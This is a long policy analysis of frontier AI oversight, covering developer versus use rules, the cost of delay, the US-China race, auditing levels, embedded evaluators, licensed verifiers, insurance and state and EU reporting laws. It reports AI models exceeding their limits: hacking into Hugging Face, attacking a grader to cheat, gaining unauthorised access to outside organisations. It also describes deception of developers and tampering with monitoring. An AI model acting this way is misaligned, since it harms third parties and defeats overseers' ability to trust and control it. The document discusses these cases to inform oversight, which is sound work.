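Those who would leave the decision with developers still support transparency requirements, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, and accept that briefly limiting access to a new model may give defenders time to prepare. They also acknowledge that attackers, unlike businesses, do not have to wait for slow organisational change, and that governments have invested too little in resilience. This underinvestment is a serious problem for their position, because a developer that releases a dangerous model cannot rely on hospitals, schools and power companies to contain the harm if they have not strengthened their defences.

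Rules about use don't cover every failure either. Amodei notes that when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, they were attacking targets nobody had asked them to attack. Narayanan and Kapoor had expected a badly behaved system to fail in less important settings long before anyone trusted it with serious decisions. These models did fail during a test, but the failure reached another company's computers.

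Narayanan and Kapoor say they would watch how quickly people adopt AI for important tasks. Their case for focusing on how AI is used would be weaker if people adopted it faster than regulators could respond, or if new models gave attackers a lasting advantage over defenders. Their argument relies on defenders having the advantage in cybersecurity.

Ball and Ramakrishnan object that rules about use can be more burdensome than rules for developers. Their main example is HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required businesses to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI that could affect a person's access to jobs, loans and other important services. The wording was so broad that a small company advertising a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because an algorithm would choose who saw the advertisement. Such rules also put responsibility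 on people who cannot detect the fault. For example, it makes little sense to require users to be careful with a model that training has made willing to blackmail them.

Rules that apply to particular models have other problems. A developer may change a model so often that nobody can say when it becomes a new one. Some dangers don't come from a model, as when a foreign spy steals a valuable algorithm. And if a law applied only to models with known dangerous abilities, developers would have a reason not to look for those abilities.

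Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the company instead. Their sample wording would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or planned to do so in the current one. Such a law could deal with everything the company does, including its security, staff vetting and internal use of models. They compare this with bank regulation, where a failure in the firm's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. A drug that has left the factory, by contrast, does not usually become more dangerous because of what its maker does later. A company might try to stay under the limit by splitting its spending between subsidiaries, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would be obvious with so few companies at the frontier.

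The proposal makes concessions to both sides. To meet supporters of use-based rules, Ball and Ramakrishnan set a high spending threshold that spares small companies, and they accept that some uses need their own rules. They also agree with supporters of model-based rules that some of the gravest risks arise during training, so the law has to apply to developers before anyone else uses the model. They would also consider a compromise in which the law would cover the whole of any company that trains a large enough model. They say they have no very good answer to the problem of dangerous models from companies behind the frontier, and if such models became common, the proposal would cover much less of the risk.

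It also leaves open who should make the final decision. The spending threshold determines which companies the law covers, but their duties could range from publishing information to the constant inspections and operating licences that nuclear plants face. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not say which duties they favour, and say they may disagree with each other. Under the lightest version, the developer would still decide when to release a model.

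### The victims of delay

Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, some people will die shortly before their disease becomes curable, and anything that slows AI down may increase the number who do.

Drug regulators have a reason to be too cautious, and defenders of developer control can warn that an agency approving AI models might develop the same habits. If a regulator approves a harmful drug, the public can see the victims and knows whom to blame. If it delays a good one, patients die of a disease they already had, and few people blame the regulator. Amodei writes that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European approval process, partly because the process is built on the assumption that candidates often don't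 work and often aren't safe.

Delay could do very great harm. About 60 million people die each year. If AI eventually prevented a tenth of these deaths, a figure chosen only for illustration, each month's delay in reaching that point would mean about 500,000 more deaths.

But this assumes that holding back a model for a month delays the cures by a month. If a new drug must spend years in trials anyway, a short delay to the model that helped design it may make a much smaller difference. Amodei expects AI to produce more drug candidates than the current system can handle. He wants faster approval for drugs and other products of AI, and worries less about regulation slowing AI itself. He now favours slowing the development of more capable models, because he thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

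Delay also has economic costs. Ball points out that developers recover much of the cost of training a frontier model in the few months after release, before competitors catch up, so each week of delay is expensive. Investors are also building data centres on the assumption that American companies can sell AI to almost the whole world. Ball thinks that if the government allowed only a hundred or so companies to use the best models, a market panic could follow and spread to the energy and equipment firms that supply the data centres. These losses would fall mainly on companies and their investors, though a panic that large would hurt many other people.

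An overseer could reduce the harm by delaying some uses and allowing others, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. A government could, for example, let medical researchers use a model early. Ball objects that nobody knows in advance who will find the best uses for a general-purpose technology. He also fears that limited access would mostly benefit people who already have money and power.

Records of how long a new model takes to produce a treatment, and which step takes longest, would help settle how much delay harms patients. If trials or factories are usually the bottleneck, the medical case against a short delay is weak.

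### Rivals who do not wait

A country that slows its own developers may let another country's developers overtake them. If the overtaking developers are less careful, a delay meant to make AI safer would make it more dangerous. Amodei rejects a complete halt to AI development partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He has compared a country three years behind in AI to an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

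How much time the United States could lose without falling behind China depends on its lead, which most recent estimates put at well under a year. The research group Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. CAISI (2026), the American government's centre for testing AI, placed the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution estimated the lead at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November 2026. Wang added that the United States had roughly seven times as much computing capacity as China and that this gap was growing.

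Other reports make the lead sound much smaller. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the difference in performance at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put it at about 3%. A lead of many months can still appear as a small percentage, because strong models all get nearly full marks on easy tests. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% on one set of competition mathematics problems and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On a set of difficult hacking challenges, the scores were about 32% and 71%. The choice of tests also matters. DeepSeek's published results suggested its model was about two months behind, whereas CAISI included tests that were not public.

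First impressions of a new model can also mislead. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that the model had "all but erased" the American lead. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, found it significantly weaker at cyber tasks than the newest frontier models. By mid-September it had dropped from third to ninth in one overall ranking, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

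One reply is that the United States can give up some of its lead to improve safety. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who often criticises Anthropic for doing too little, agrees with Amodei on this. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and that the country has other ways to hold China back. Amodei wants tighter export controls on advanced chips for the same purpose.

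The six months of outside examination that Anderljung and colleagues recommended would use up most of a seven-month lead if developers stopped all other work during that time. But a company can train its next model while outsiders examine the last one, so a delay before release reduces the lead in publicly available models and may barely affect the lead in what companies can build. Pacing uses up more of the lead because it slows development itself.

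Even then, a month of American restraint may not let China catch up by a full month. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) observe that some of China's progress comes from the United States. For example, Chinese companies use smuggled chips and train models on the outputs of American ones, a technique called distillation. If American models improved more slowly, Chinese developers would have less to copy. Stopping distillation and smuggling might preserve more of the American lead.

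China may also have its own reasons for caution. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that accidents from careless use of AI mostly harm the country where they happen, so governments have little reason to compete by lowering their standards. They note that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations. This reasoning doesn't cover military AI or cyberattacks, where the victims may be abroad. In September 2026 China's state security minister warned of cyberattacks, data leaks and threats to the country's political system. His warning suggests the government has an interest in controlling AI, but it could control its companies and still want them to win.

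The argument from rivals would be much weaker if Chinese progress slowed when American progress did, or if both governments accepted limits that each could verify. It would be much stronger if Chinese models led on tests that no developer had seen beforehand. Even then, the argument would mainly concern how fast to develop AI rather than who should decide. A government can take foreign rivals into account as well as a company can, and it has intelligence agencies that track them.

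### Careful developers and careless overseers

A developer may understand the dangers better, and take them more seriously, than the people appointed to oversee it. Ball recalls a leaked draft presidential order that dismissed catastrophic risk from AI as a "purely speculative suspicion". Seven months later, the same administration was restricting new models because of security fears. A company that had worked on these risks for years might reasonably hesitate to hand its decisions to officials whose views changed so quickly.

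But an overseer who can only block releases can't force a careful developer to be careless, because the company can still hold back a model that the overseer would allow. Oversight can still make a careful company less safe, for instance if officials order it to remove a safeguard, or if its safety staff spend their time on paperwork. Official approval may also persuade customers that a rival's weaker safeguards are good enough. These are reasons to limit an overseer's powers and the paperwork it can demand, but not to leave a less careful company without an overseer.

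In Amodei's "race to the top", a responsible developer can influence less careful companies without outside oversight. Besides competing for staff and customers, it can publish safety techniques for others to copy and show the public what the risks are. On this view, the industry is safer with a careful company near the front than if that company had stayed out.

But Anthropic has to build powerful models to have this influence. Amodei acknowledges that the race to the top works better for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks the influence isn't worth the acceleration, because rivals copy Anthropic's pursuit of superintelligence along with its safety practices, and he considers even the best of those practices woefully inadequate. Since Amodei says the method still works to some extent for a company that is behind, Mowshowitz sees less reason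 for Anthropic to lead. He also suspects that some job candidates praise a safety practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would give rivals a false idea of what attracts staff.

Others doubt that the leading company is careful enough to set the example. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" (quoted in Mok, 2026, *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*). This is one person's judgement, but Coxon had spent three years helping to train the companies' models. Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic, which he thinks is winning the race, sees a potential market of $30 trillion.

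One test of the theory is whether rivals adopt safety practices that are expensive or slow them down, and whether they do so before a law requires it. If they copied only the cheap and visible ones, or dropped the expensive ones when competition became fierce, the race to the top would be a poor substitute for outside oversight. Embedded evaluators might have been a good test, because Anthropic committed to them before anyone required it to. But the White House then called for similar steps across the industry, so if other companies follow, it will be hard to tell whether they are responding to Anthropic or to the government.

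## Private auditors, evaluators and insurers as overseers

If officials know too little to judge frontier models, a government could delegate the job to private organisations that know more. An auditing firm can pay for specialists a ministry cannot afford and change its tests without waiting for a new law. But it lacks authority of its own, so it sees only what a contract or statute entitles it to see, and a developer can ignore its findings unless the law or a customer attaches consequences to them.

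Proposals for private oversight mostly follow four designs. Auditors examine a developer against a standard, embedded evaluators work inside it, independent verification organisations certify it under a government licence, and insurers agree to pay for some of the harm it causes. In most versions, the developer picks its own overseer. The designs differ more in how much the overseer can see and what it loses if it is wrong.

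### Audits at four levels

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of developers' claims about safety and security, and evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor must have deep and secure access to non-public information. The definition includes standards because a company that accurately reports its weak security can still be unsafe.

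One proposal would have auditors cover deliberate misuse, unintended AI behaviour, theft of or tampering with models and data, and harms from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. It leaves out wider changes, such as a whole society losing skills, because these are hard to link to what one company did or failed to do.

An audit can also assess one system correctly but miss other risks at the company. The auditor may test the public chatbot and never learn of an internal model with wider permissions, or the company may loosen a filter the week after the test. Parts that are safe separately may be dangerous together. Thieves who copy a model from a poorly guarded training computer can run it without the public version's filters. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

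They propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | Duration | Main access | What it can establish | What it can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with some filters off; a few internal documents | No glaring faults in that system | Abilities that take skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
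| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the inner workings of key systems; samples of training and test records; staff interviews | The company follows its policies in the areas sampled | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models in full, and authority to examine any system or decision | No significant safety gaps and little room for concealment | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
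| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | As AAL-3, plus tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections | Compliance, even if the company is trying hard to cheat | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1 the auditors mostly trust what the company tells them. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2 the auditors repeat a sample of the company's own tests, check that the model they examined is the one customers use, and interview staff to find out whether people follow the written release procedure. These checks should catch carelessness and companies that report only favourable results.

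AAL-3 auditors follow training runs and release decisions as they happen, and someone other than the company has to pay them. AAL-4 uses methods from arms control, including unannounced inspections and destructive testing of sample hardware to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues think it may be necessary to verify a safety agreement between the United States and China.

For now, they recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. A leading company could be defined as one that, within the past year, has produced a system no more than three months behind the best. In January 2026 they counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. They expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026 and thought the two higher levels might follow in 2027 if large investments began soon. Audits at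 AAL-1 and AAL-2 rely on the company not actively deceiving the auditor, so they offer little to someone worried mainly about fraud.

At these levels the company would normally hire the auditor. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement, so that a company cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry. The company may correct factual errors and fix faults before publication. Its board and executives receive the full report, a regulator sometimes does too, and the public gets a summary or a redacted copy. The findings expire if the company changes something they depended on.

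A bad audit result has no automatic consequences, though a hospital might refuse to buy the model or a government might exclude the company from contracts. Brundage and colleagues would strengthen this pressure by writing audits into government purchasing rules. They would also create a body that audits the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation, modeled on the board that Congress set up to oversee accounting firms after Enron collapsed.

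Illinois has made a narrower kind of audit compulsory. SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. Neither California nor New York requires this, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The duty applies to companies that train frontier models and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*). The auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of these models and must assess the company's internal controls (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the company must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of documents it has published.

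The auditor therefore gets generous access to answer a limited question. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, quotes the statute as requiring an audit of compliance with the section on safety frameworks, although Skadden says the audit covers the Act's obligations in general. Each developer writes its own framework, so a company might pass by following undemanding rules.

The penalties are also small. Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments, puts the maximum at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the state attorney general can seek penalties. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. An AAL-2 audit would cost about the same amount, so the fine alone gives a company little reason to pay for a thorough audit.

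### Evaluators inside the company

An auditor who visits once a year can miss anything the company starts and finishes between visits. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier developer host embedded evaluators, as Anthropic has since done with METR. The evaluators would check that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess alignment.

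A release tester has limited time to examine a finished model. An embedded evaluator can also study how the company trained it, which Amodei expressly included in the proposal. In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's models tried to hack into the grader, the program that scored their performance. If a model managed something similar during training, it would get high marks for cheating, and more training would strengthen the habit. The finished model might then do well on its release tests by cheating on them too. The training records could show where the habit came from, but a release tester does not normally have them.

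Someone inside the company can also look at what a model has done in weeks of real work. The early tests of Mythos Preview could not simulate long working sessions well, but an evaluator with records of real sessions would not need to simulate them. The same person might also learn things that no test of the model would reveal, such as which tests the company decided not to run or how long a warning took to reach someone who could act on it.

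Amodei also considers embedded evaluators the main way to verify a promise to slow down. If several developers agreed to pace their work, each would worry that another was still training a stronger model in private. Testing released models would not rule this out, but evaluators with access to a company's computing records could look for an undisclosed training run.

Employee-like access is still limited, because companies keep many secrets from most of their staff. AAL-3 goes further by giving auditors authority to examine any system, process or decision. Embedded evaluators may also have little power when they find something wrong. The role Amodei describes is to verify, report and help assess, not to halt a training run. If Anthropic rejected a warning, the evaluators' strongest response would probably be to publish it, and Anthropic could end the arrangement, which it entered voluntarily.

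Amodei cites banking as a precedent, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. But bank supervisors in the United States are public officials. The bank does not choose them and cannot send them away, and their agencies can order it to change its practices. They usually keep their findings confidential, partly because publishing doubts about a bank could cause a run on it. METR has much less authority than a bank supervisor but more freedom to publish its findings.

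Even supervisors with legal powers can fail to use them in time. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve had 31 unresolved findings against it. An evaluator who depends on a company's goodwill is in a weaker position to insist that the company fix its problems.

### Licensed verifiers and protection from lawsuits

An independent verification organisation, or IVO, gets its authority from a government licence. The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a low enough risk of catastrophe, and licenses private bodies with a credible plan for checking it. A developer hires an IVO, which chooses its own tests, examines the company and decides whether to certify it. The government supervises the IVOs and can take away a licence.

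In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the Institute for Law & AI traces the idea of private oversight to several people. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield calls her version "regulatory markets", in which developers must buy oversight from private regulators that governments license and hold accountable. Ball has argued for "private governance" and compares it to bank supervision. The nonprofit Fathom turned Ball's version into model legislation. Supporters hope competition will make private verifiers improve their methods faster than a legislature could revise a law.

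One way to get developers to take part is to offer them protection from lawsuits. California's SB 813, which Fathom backed, would have shielded developers from tort claims (lawsuits for harm) if they met the standards of a private body accredited by the state attorney general. The public would get an inspection before anything went wrong, and developers would know in advance what they had to do, instead of waiting for a jury to decide after a disaster whether their precautions had been reasonable.

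The value of the offer depends on how much a developer expects to lose to lawsuits. Suppose certification and the safeguards it requires cost $30 million a year. A developer that expects to lose $50 million a year to lawsuits will take the offer, but one that expects to lose $10 million will not. If courts rarely hold developers liable, protection from lawsuits is worth little and few developers will want it. The trade therefore works best where liability is already strong, but victims also stand to lose the most there.

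A liability shield also removes one reason to be careful. Developers often know about dangers that an outside standard has missed, and the risk of being sued gives them a financial reason to act on that knowledge. A fully protected company needs only its certificate to satisfy the law. This is a problem for people who favour private governance on the grounds that developers know their models best, because the shield weakens developers' incentive to use what they know.

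The Institute for Law & AI mainly objects that developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them. If every certificate gives the same legal protection, a strict verifier that requires $20 million of extra safeguards will lose customers to one that doesn't. Fathom answers that the government can revoke a verifier's licence if its work proves inadequate in practice. That threat is weaker for rare disasters. If a lax verifier lets through a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe, there is a 90% chance that none will happen in ten years, and until one does, its record will look as good as a strict competitor's. To catch it sooner, the government would have to check the quality of its assessments directly, which requires some of the expertise that the scheme was meant to let officials do without.

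California's SB 813 failed in the 2026 session. That spring, Connecticut passed a milder version that lets its consumer-protection department approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs) in a multiyear pilot. Certification will help a company in court, but an injured person can still argue that the company should have done more. Virginia has told a state commission to study the idea.

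### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would make verification compulsory for the largest developers. Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. The sponsors say they want one national standard that concentrates on the biggest companies and spares smaller ones (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

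The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year to check that they follow it. A developer counts as large if, over the past three years, it took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. The developer and the auditor could not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee could not depend on the result. The developer would have to give the auditor timely access to whatever the auditor reasonably needed, but could insist that the auditor read sensitive documents on the premises and take no copies. An AAL-2 audit at $1 million would cost a large developer at most 0.1% of what it had spent on developing AI over those three years.

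A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also have to retain an IVO. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license IVOs. While the annual auditor checks whether the company follows its rules, the IVO has to judge whether those rules and the company's safeguards are good enough, including for models that only employees use.

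The IVO would report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months. The company would have 14 days to say what it will do about any recommended repairs, and the IVO would then have seven days to say whether that response is adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company would have to send the government a summary of the findings that includes the IVO's opinion, and publish a redacted copy of the report. If new information undermined an earlier verdict, the IVO would have seven days to submit a supplementary report.

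A company that denied access or missed these deadlines could face fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. It is less clear what would happen to a company that answered on time but declined to make the repairs, because the bill leaves the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory. But an IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend the model.

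The IVO would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. The bill counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident of certain kinds could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. Suppose a model would save 10,000 lives through new medicines but has a 1% chance of killing 500,000 people. The expected deaths are 5,000, so on a simple reading the model passes. Whether anyone should impose that risk on 500,000 people is a moral question, and the bill would leave it first to a private firm hired by the developer.

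An IVO could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it showed that it had identified the fault and recommended a sufficient repair that the developer failed to make. This gives the IVO a good reason to report faults, and perhaps to report too many. But people harmed by a catastrophe could sue it only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. This protection from lawsuits may persuade more firms to enter a new and risky business, but it also means that other people will bear most of the losses from a verifier's mistakes.

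King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the bill for licensing verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill would override state safeguards and give whistleblowers no way to report violations. Some in the industry had complained that an earlier draft was too strict. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes one objection to its "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing requirements.

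The bill would affect the states immediately. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the Illinois law among those whose audit and transparency rules the bill is meant to displace. Federal audits would start within a year of enactment, so if Congress passed the bill in early 2027, they would begin around when Illinois had planned to start its own.

That timetable is uncertain. In August, Suhas Subramanyam, one of the sponsors, was pressing for a September markup, where a committee amends a bill and votes on it. He also wanted to add language on containing models after the break-in at Hugging Face, according to Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

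### Liability and compulsory insurance

The Institute for Law & AI proposes replacing hired verifiers with insurers. If the law required developers to carry liability insurance, insurers would have to judge how dangerous each developer was before setting a price, and would lose their own money if they judged badly.

Ordinary liability does not achieve this for very large harms. The developer in the earlier example is worth $100 billion and has a 1% chance of causing a $300 billion disaster. It will not pay $0.8 billion for a safeguard that halves the risk, because it cannot lose more than it has.

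Now suppose the law requires insurance for the whole $300 billion. Before the insurer's costs and profit, a fair premium is $3 billion without the safeguard and $1.5 billion with it. The developer saves $1.5 billion by spending $0.8 billion, so it buys the safeguard.

In this example, the developer gains from adopting the safeguard only if the policy covers more than $60 billion. If the policy pays only the first $20 billion, the safeguard reduces the premium by $0.1 billion and the developer's own expected loss by $0.5 billion, which together is less than the safeguard costs.

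The developer would still choose its overseer, but it would have less to gain from choosing a lax one. An insurer would require information before offering cover and could send its own experts to inspect the company. It would then quote a price and perhaps set conditions, such as better security or a limit on who may use a model. If the inspection went badly, it could charge more or refuse cover. If insurance were compulsory, a developer that no insurer would accept could not legally operate, which could give private companies something close to a veto over whether it operates.

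All this depends on whether the insurer can tell that a safeguard is in place and works. If it can't, careful and careless developers will pay the same premium, and insurance may even make developers less careful, because someone else pays for the damage. Insurers would therefore need the same tests and access as auditors. Insurance adds a customer for the audit who loses money if the audit is wrong.

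It is doubtful whether insurers can price events that have never happened. Motor insurers set premiums using records of millions of accidents, but no such records exist for a $300 billion AI disaster. Insurers can construct scenarios, study near misses and ask experts, but their estimates will vary widely. If one insurer puts the chance of the disaster at 0.1% and another at 5%, their fair premiums for $300 billion of cover are $300 million and $15 billion. Halving the risk would save the developer $150 million with the first insurer and $7.5 billion with the second, so the $0.8 billion safeguard would pay for itself only with the second. A developer would choose the cheaper insurer, which might collect premiums for many years before anyone learned that it had charged too little.

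A rough price may still be useful if insurers can tell which developers are safer. Discounts for particular safeguards would then encourage safer practices, even if the overall premium was badly wrong. But some insurers may be unwilling to cover AI developers at any price. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to settle insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies, and recommend that governments buying from frontier developers require explicit cover.

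Insurers also rely on most customers not making claims at the same time. Car crashes are largely independent, whereas a single flaw in a widely used model could lead thousands of businesses to make claims on the same day. An insurer that has promised to pay $300 billion but has $20 billion in capital is in much the same position as the uninsured developer, since any loss above $20 billion falls on someone else. Premiums also wouldn't reflect the risk of human extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim.

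Governments have dealt with part of this problem in nuclear power. American law requires each large plant to carry $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's large reactors must contribute, which raises the total to about $16 billion. Beyond that, the law limits the operators' liability and leaves Congress to decide how to compensate the victims. A similar pool for AI would be far too small for a $300 billion disaster, but each developer would have a financial reason to care about its competitors' safety, because it would have to help pay for their accidents.

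## Governments as overseers

A government can compel a developer to answer questions and punish one that refuses. Most governments that oversee frontier developers have so far used this authority mainly to collect information. The European Union also requires developers to reduce the risks they find. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and members of Congress proposed plans for a stronger federal role in the United States. The plans differ most over whether officials could stop a model.

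### Incident reports in California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later. Both cover companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Most of the duties fall on large developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. They must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. The legal texts, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, differ mainly in how soon a company must report an incident and how much it pays if it doesn't.

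| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after concluding, or having good reason to believe, that it happened |
| Deadline if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority | The same |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
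| Maximum fine for a large developer | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Registration | None | A statement of owners and contacts, renewed every two years |

The deadlines matter less than the definition of a critical safety incident, which is narrow and almost identical in the two laws. Four kinds of event count:

- Someone steals, tampers with or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this leads to death or injury.
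- A catastrophic risk comes true, which means that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

If a thief copied a company's best model, neither law would require the company to report the theft until somebody got hurt. The July break-in at Hugging Face would probably have been reportable only if OpenAI's models had also deceived OpenAI. Legislators chose this limit when they changed SB 53 to count some kinds of incident only if they cause harm, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

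They also lowered the maximum fine in California from $10 million to $1 million. New York cut its maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million too, and from $30 million to $3 million for repeat violations, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but neither law sets a fine for those that fail to.

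Under both laws, a large developer that breaks its own safety framework can face a fine, even though no official chose what the framework contains. The developer can still loosen the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

New York comes closer than California to requiring a licence. From 2027 a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current registration statement. But nothing in the act lets officials reject a statement because the model is dangerous, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. The state's new AI oversight office can write further rules on reporting and publication. It made its first full-time hire in September 2026, when the governor said the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch" (Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov.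 Hochul announces* (2026)). In November the state's attorney general, who would have to sue for the larger fines, set up a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026)).

The public will see little of what the two states collect. Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use are exempt from public records laws. California will publish anonymised totals every year from 2027 and New York from 2028. These totals will be enough to show whether incidents are becoming more common, but customers will not be able to tell which companies had them.

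### The European duty to reduce risk

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must reduce serious risks as well as report on them. The act presumes that a general-purpose model has "systemic risk", meaning that it could do serious harm across the EU, if training it took more than 10^25 operations. This is a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Article 55 then requires the developer to test the model (including by attacking it as a hostile user would), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model from theft.

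The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. The safety chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The developer decides in advance how much risk it will accept and sends the AI Office a report on each new model, normally by the time of release.

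The code defines an incident more broadly than the American state laws do. A signatory must report a serious security breach, including the theft of a model's weights, within five days. It has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten to report a death.

It also requires outside evaluators, unless the new model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer looked early for qualified evaluators and could not find any. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. This exception is reasonable while few qualified evaluators exist, but it means a developer can release a model without outside evaluation because evaluators are scarce, rather than having to wait. The evaluator's opinion does not bind the developer, which still decides whether the risk is acceptable. The Commission can overrule the developer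 by restricting or recalling the model.

The fines are far larger than those in the American states. A company with $10 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to 3% of it, or $300 million.

By December 2026 the Commission had used only its power to request information. Its first requests, in August, included additional questions on Article 55 for developers of models with systemic risk, as Mätzler reports. A second set concerned the break-in at Hugging Face and an incident in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report, says that the AI Office sent this set after it found that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, whether they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed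 afterwards, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

In early December the European Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open before the end of the month.

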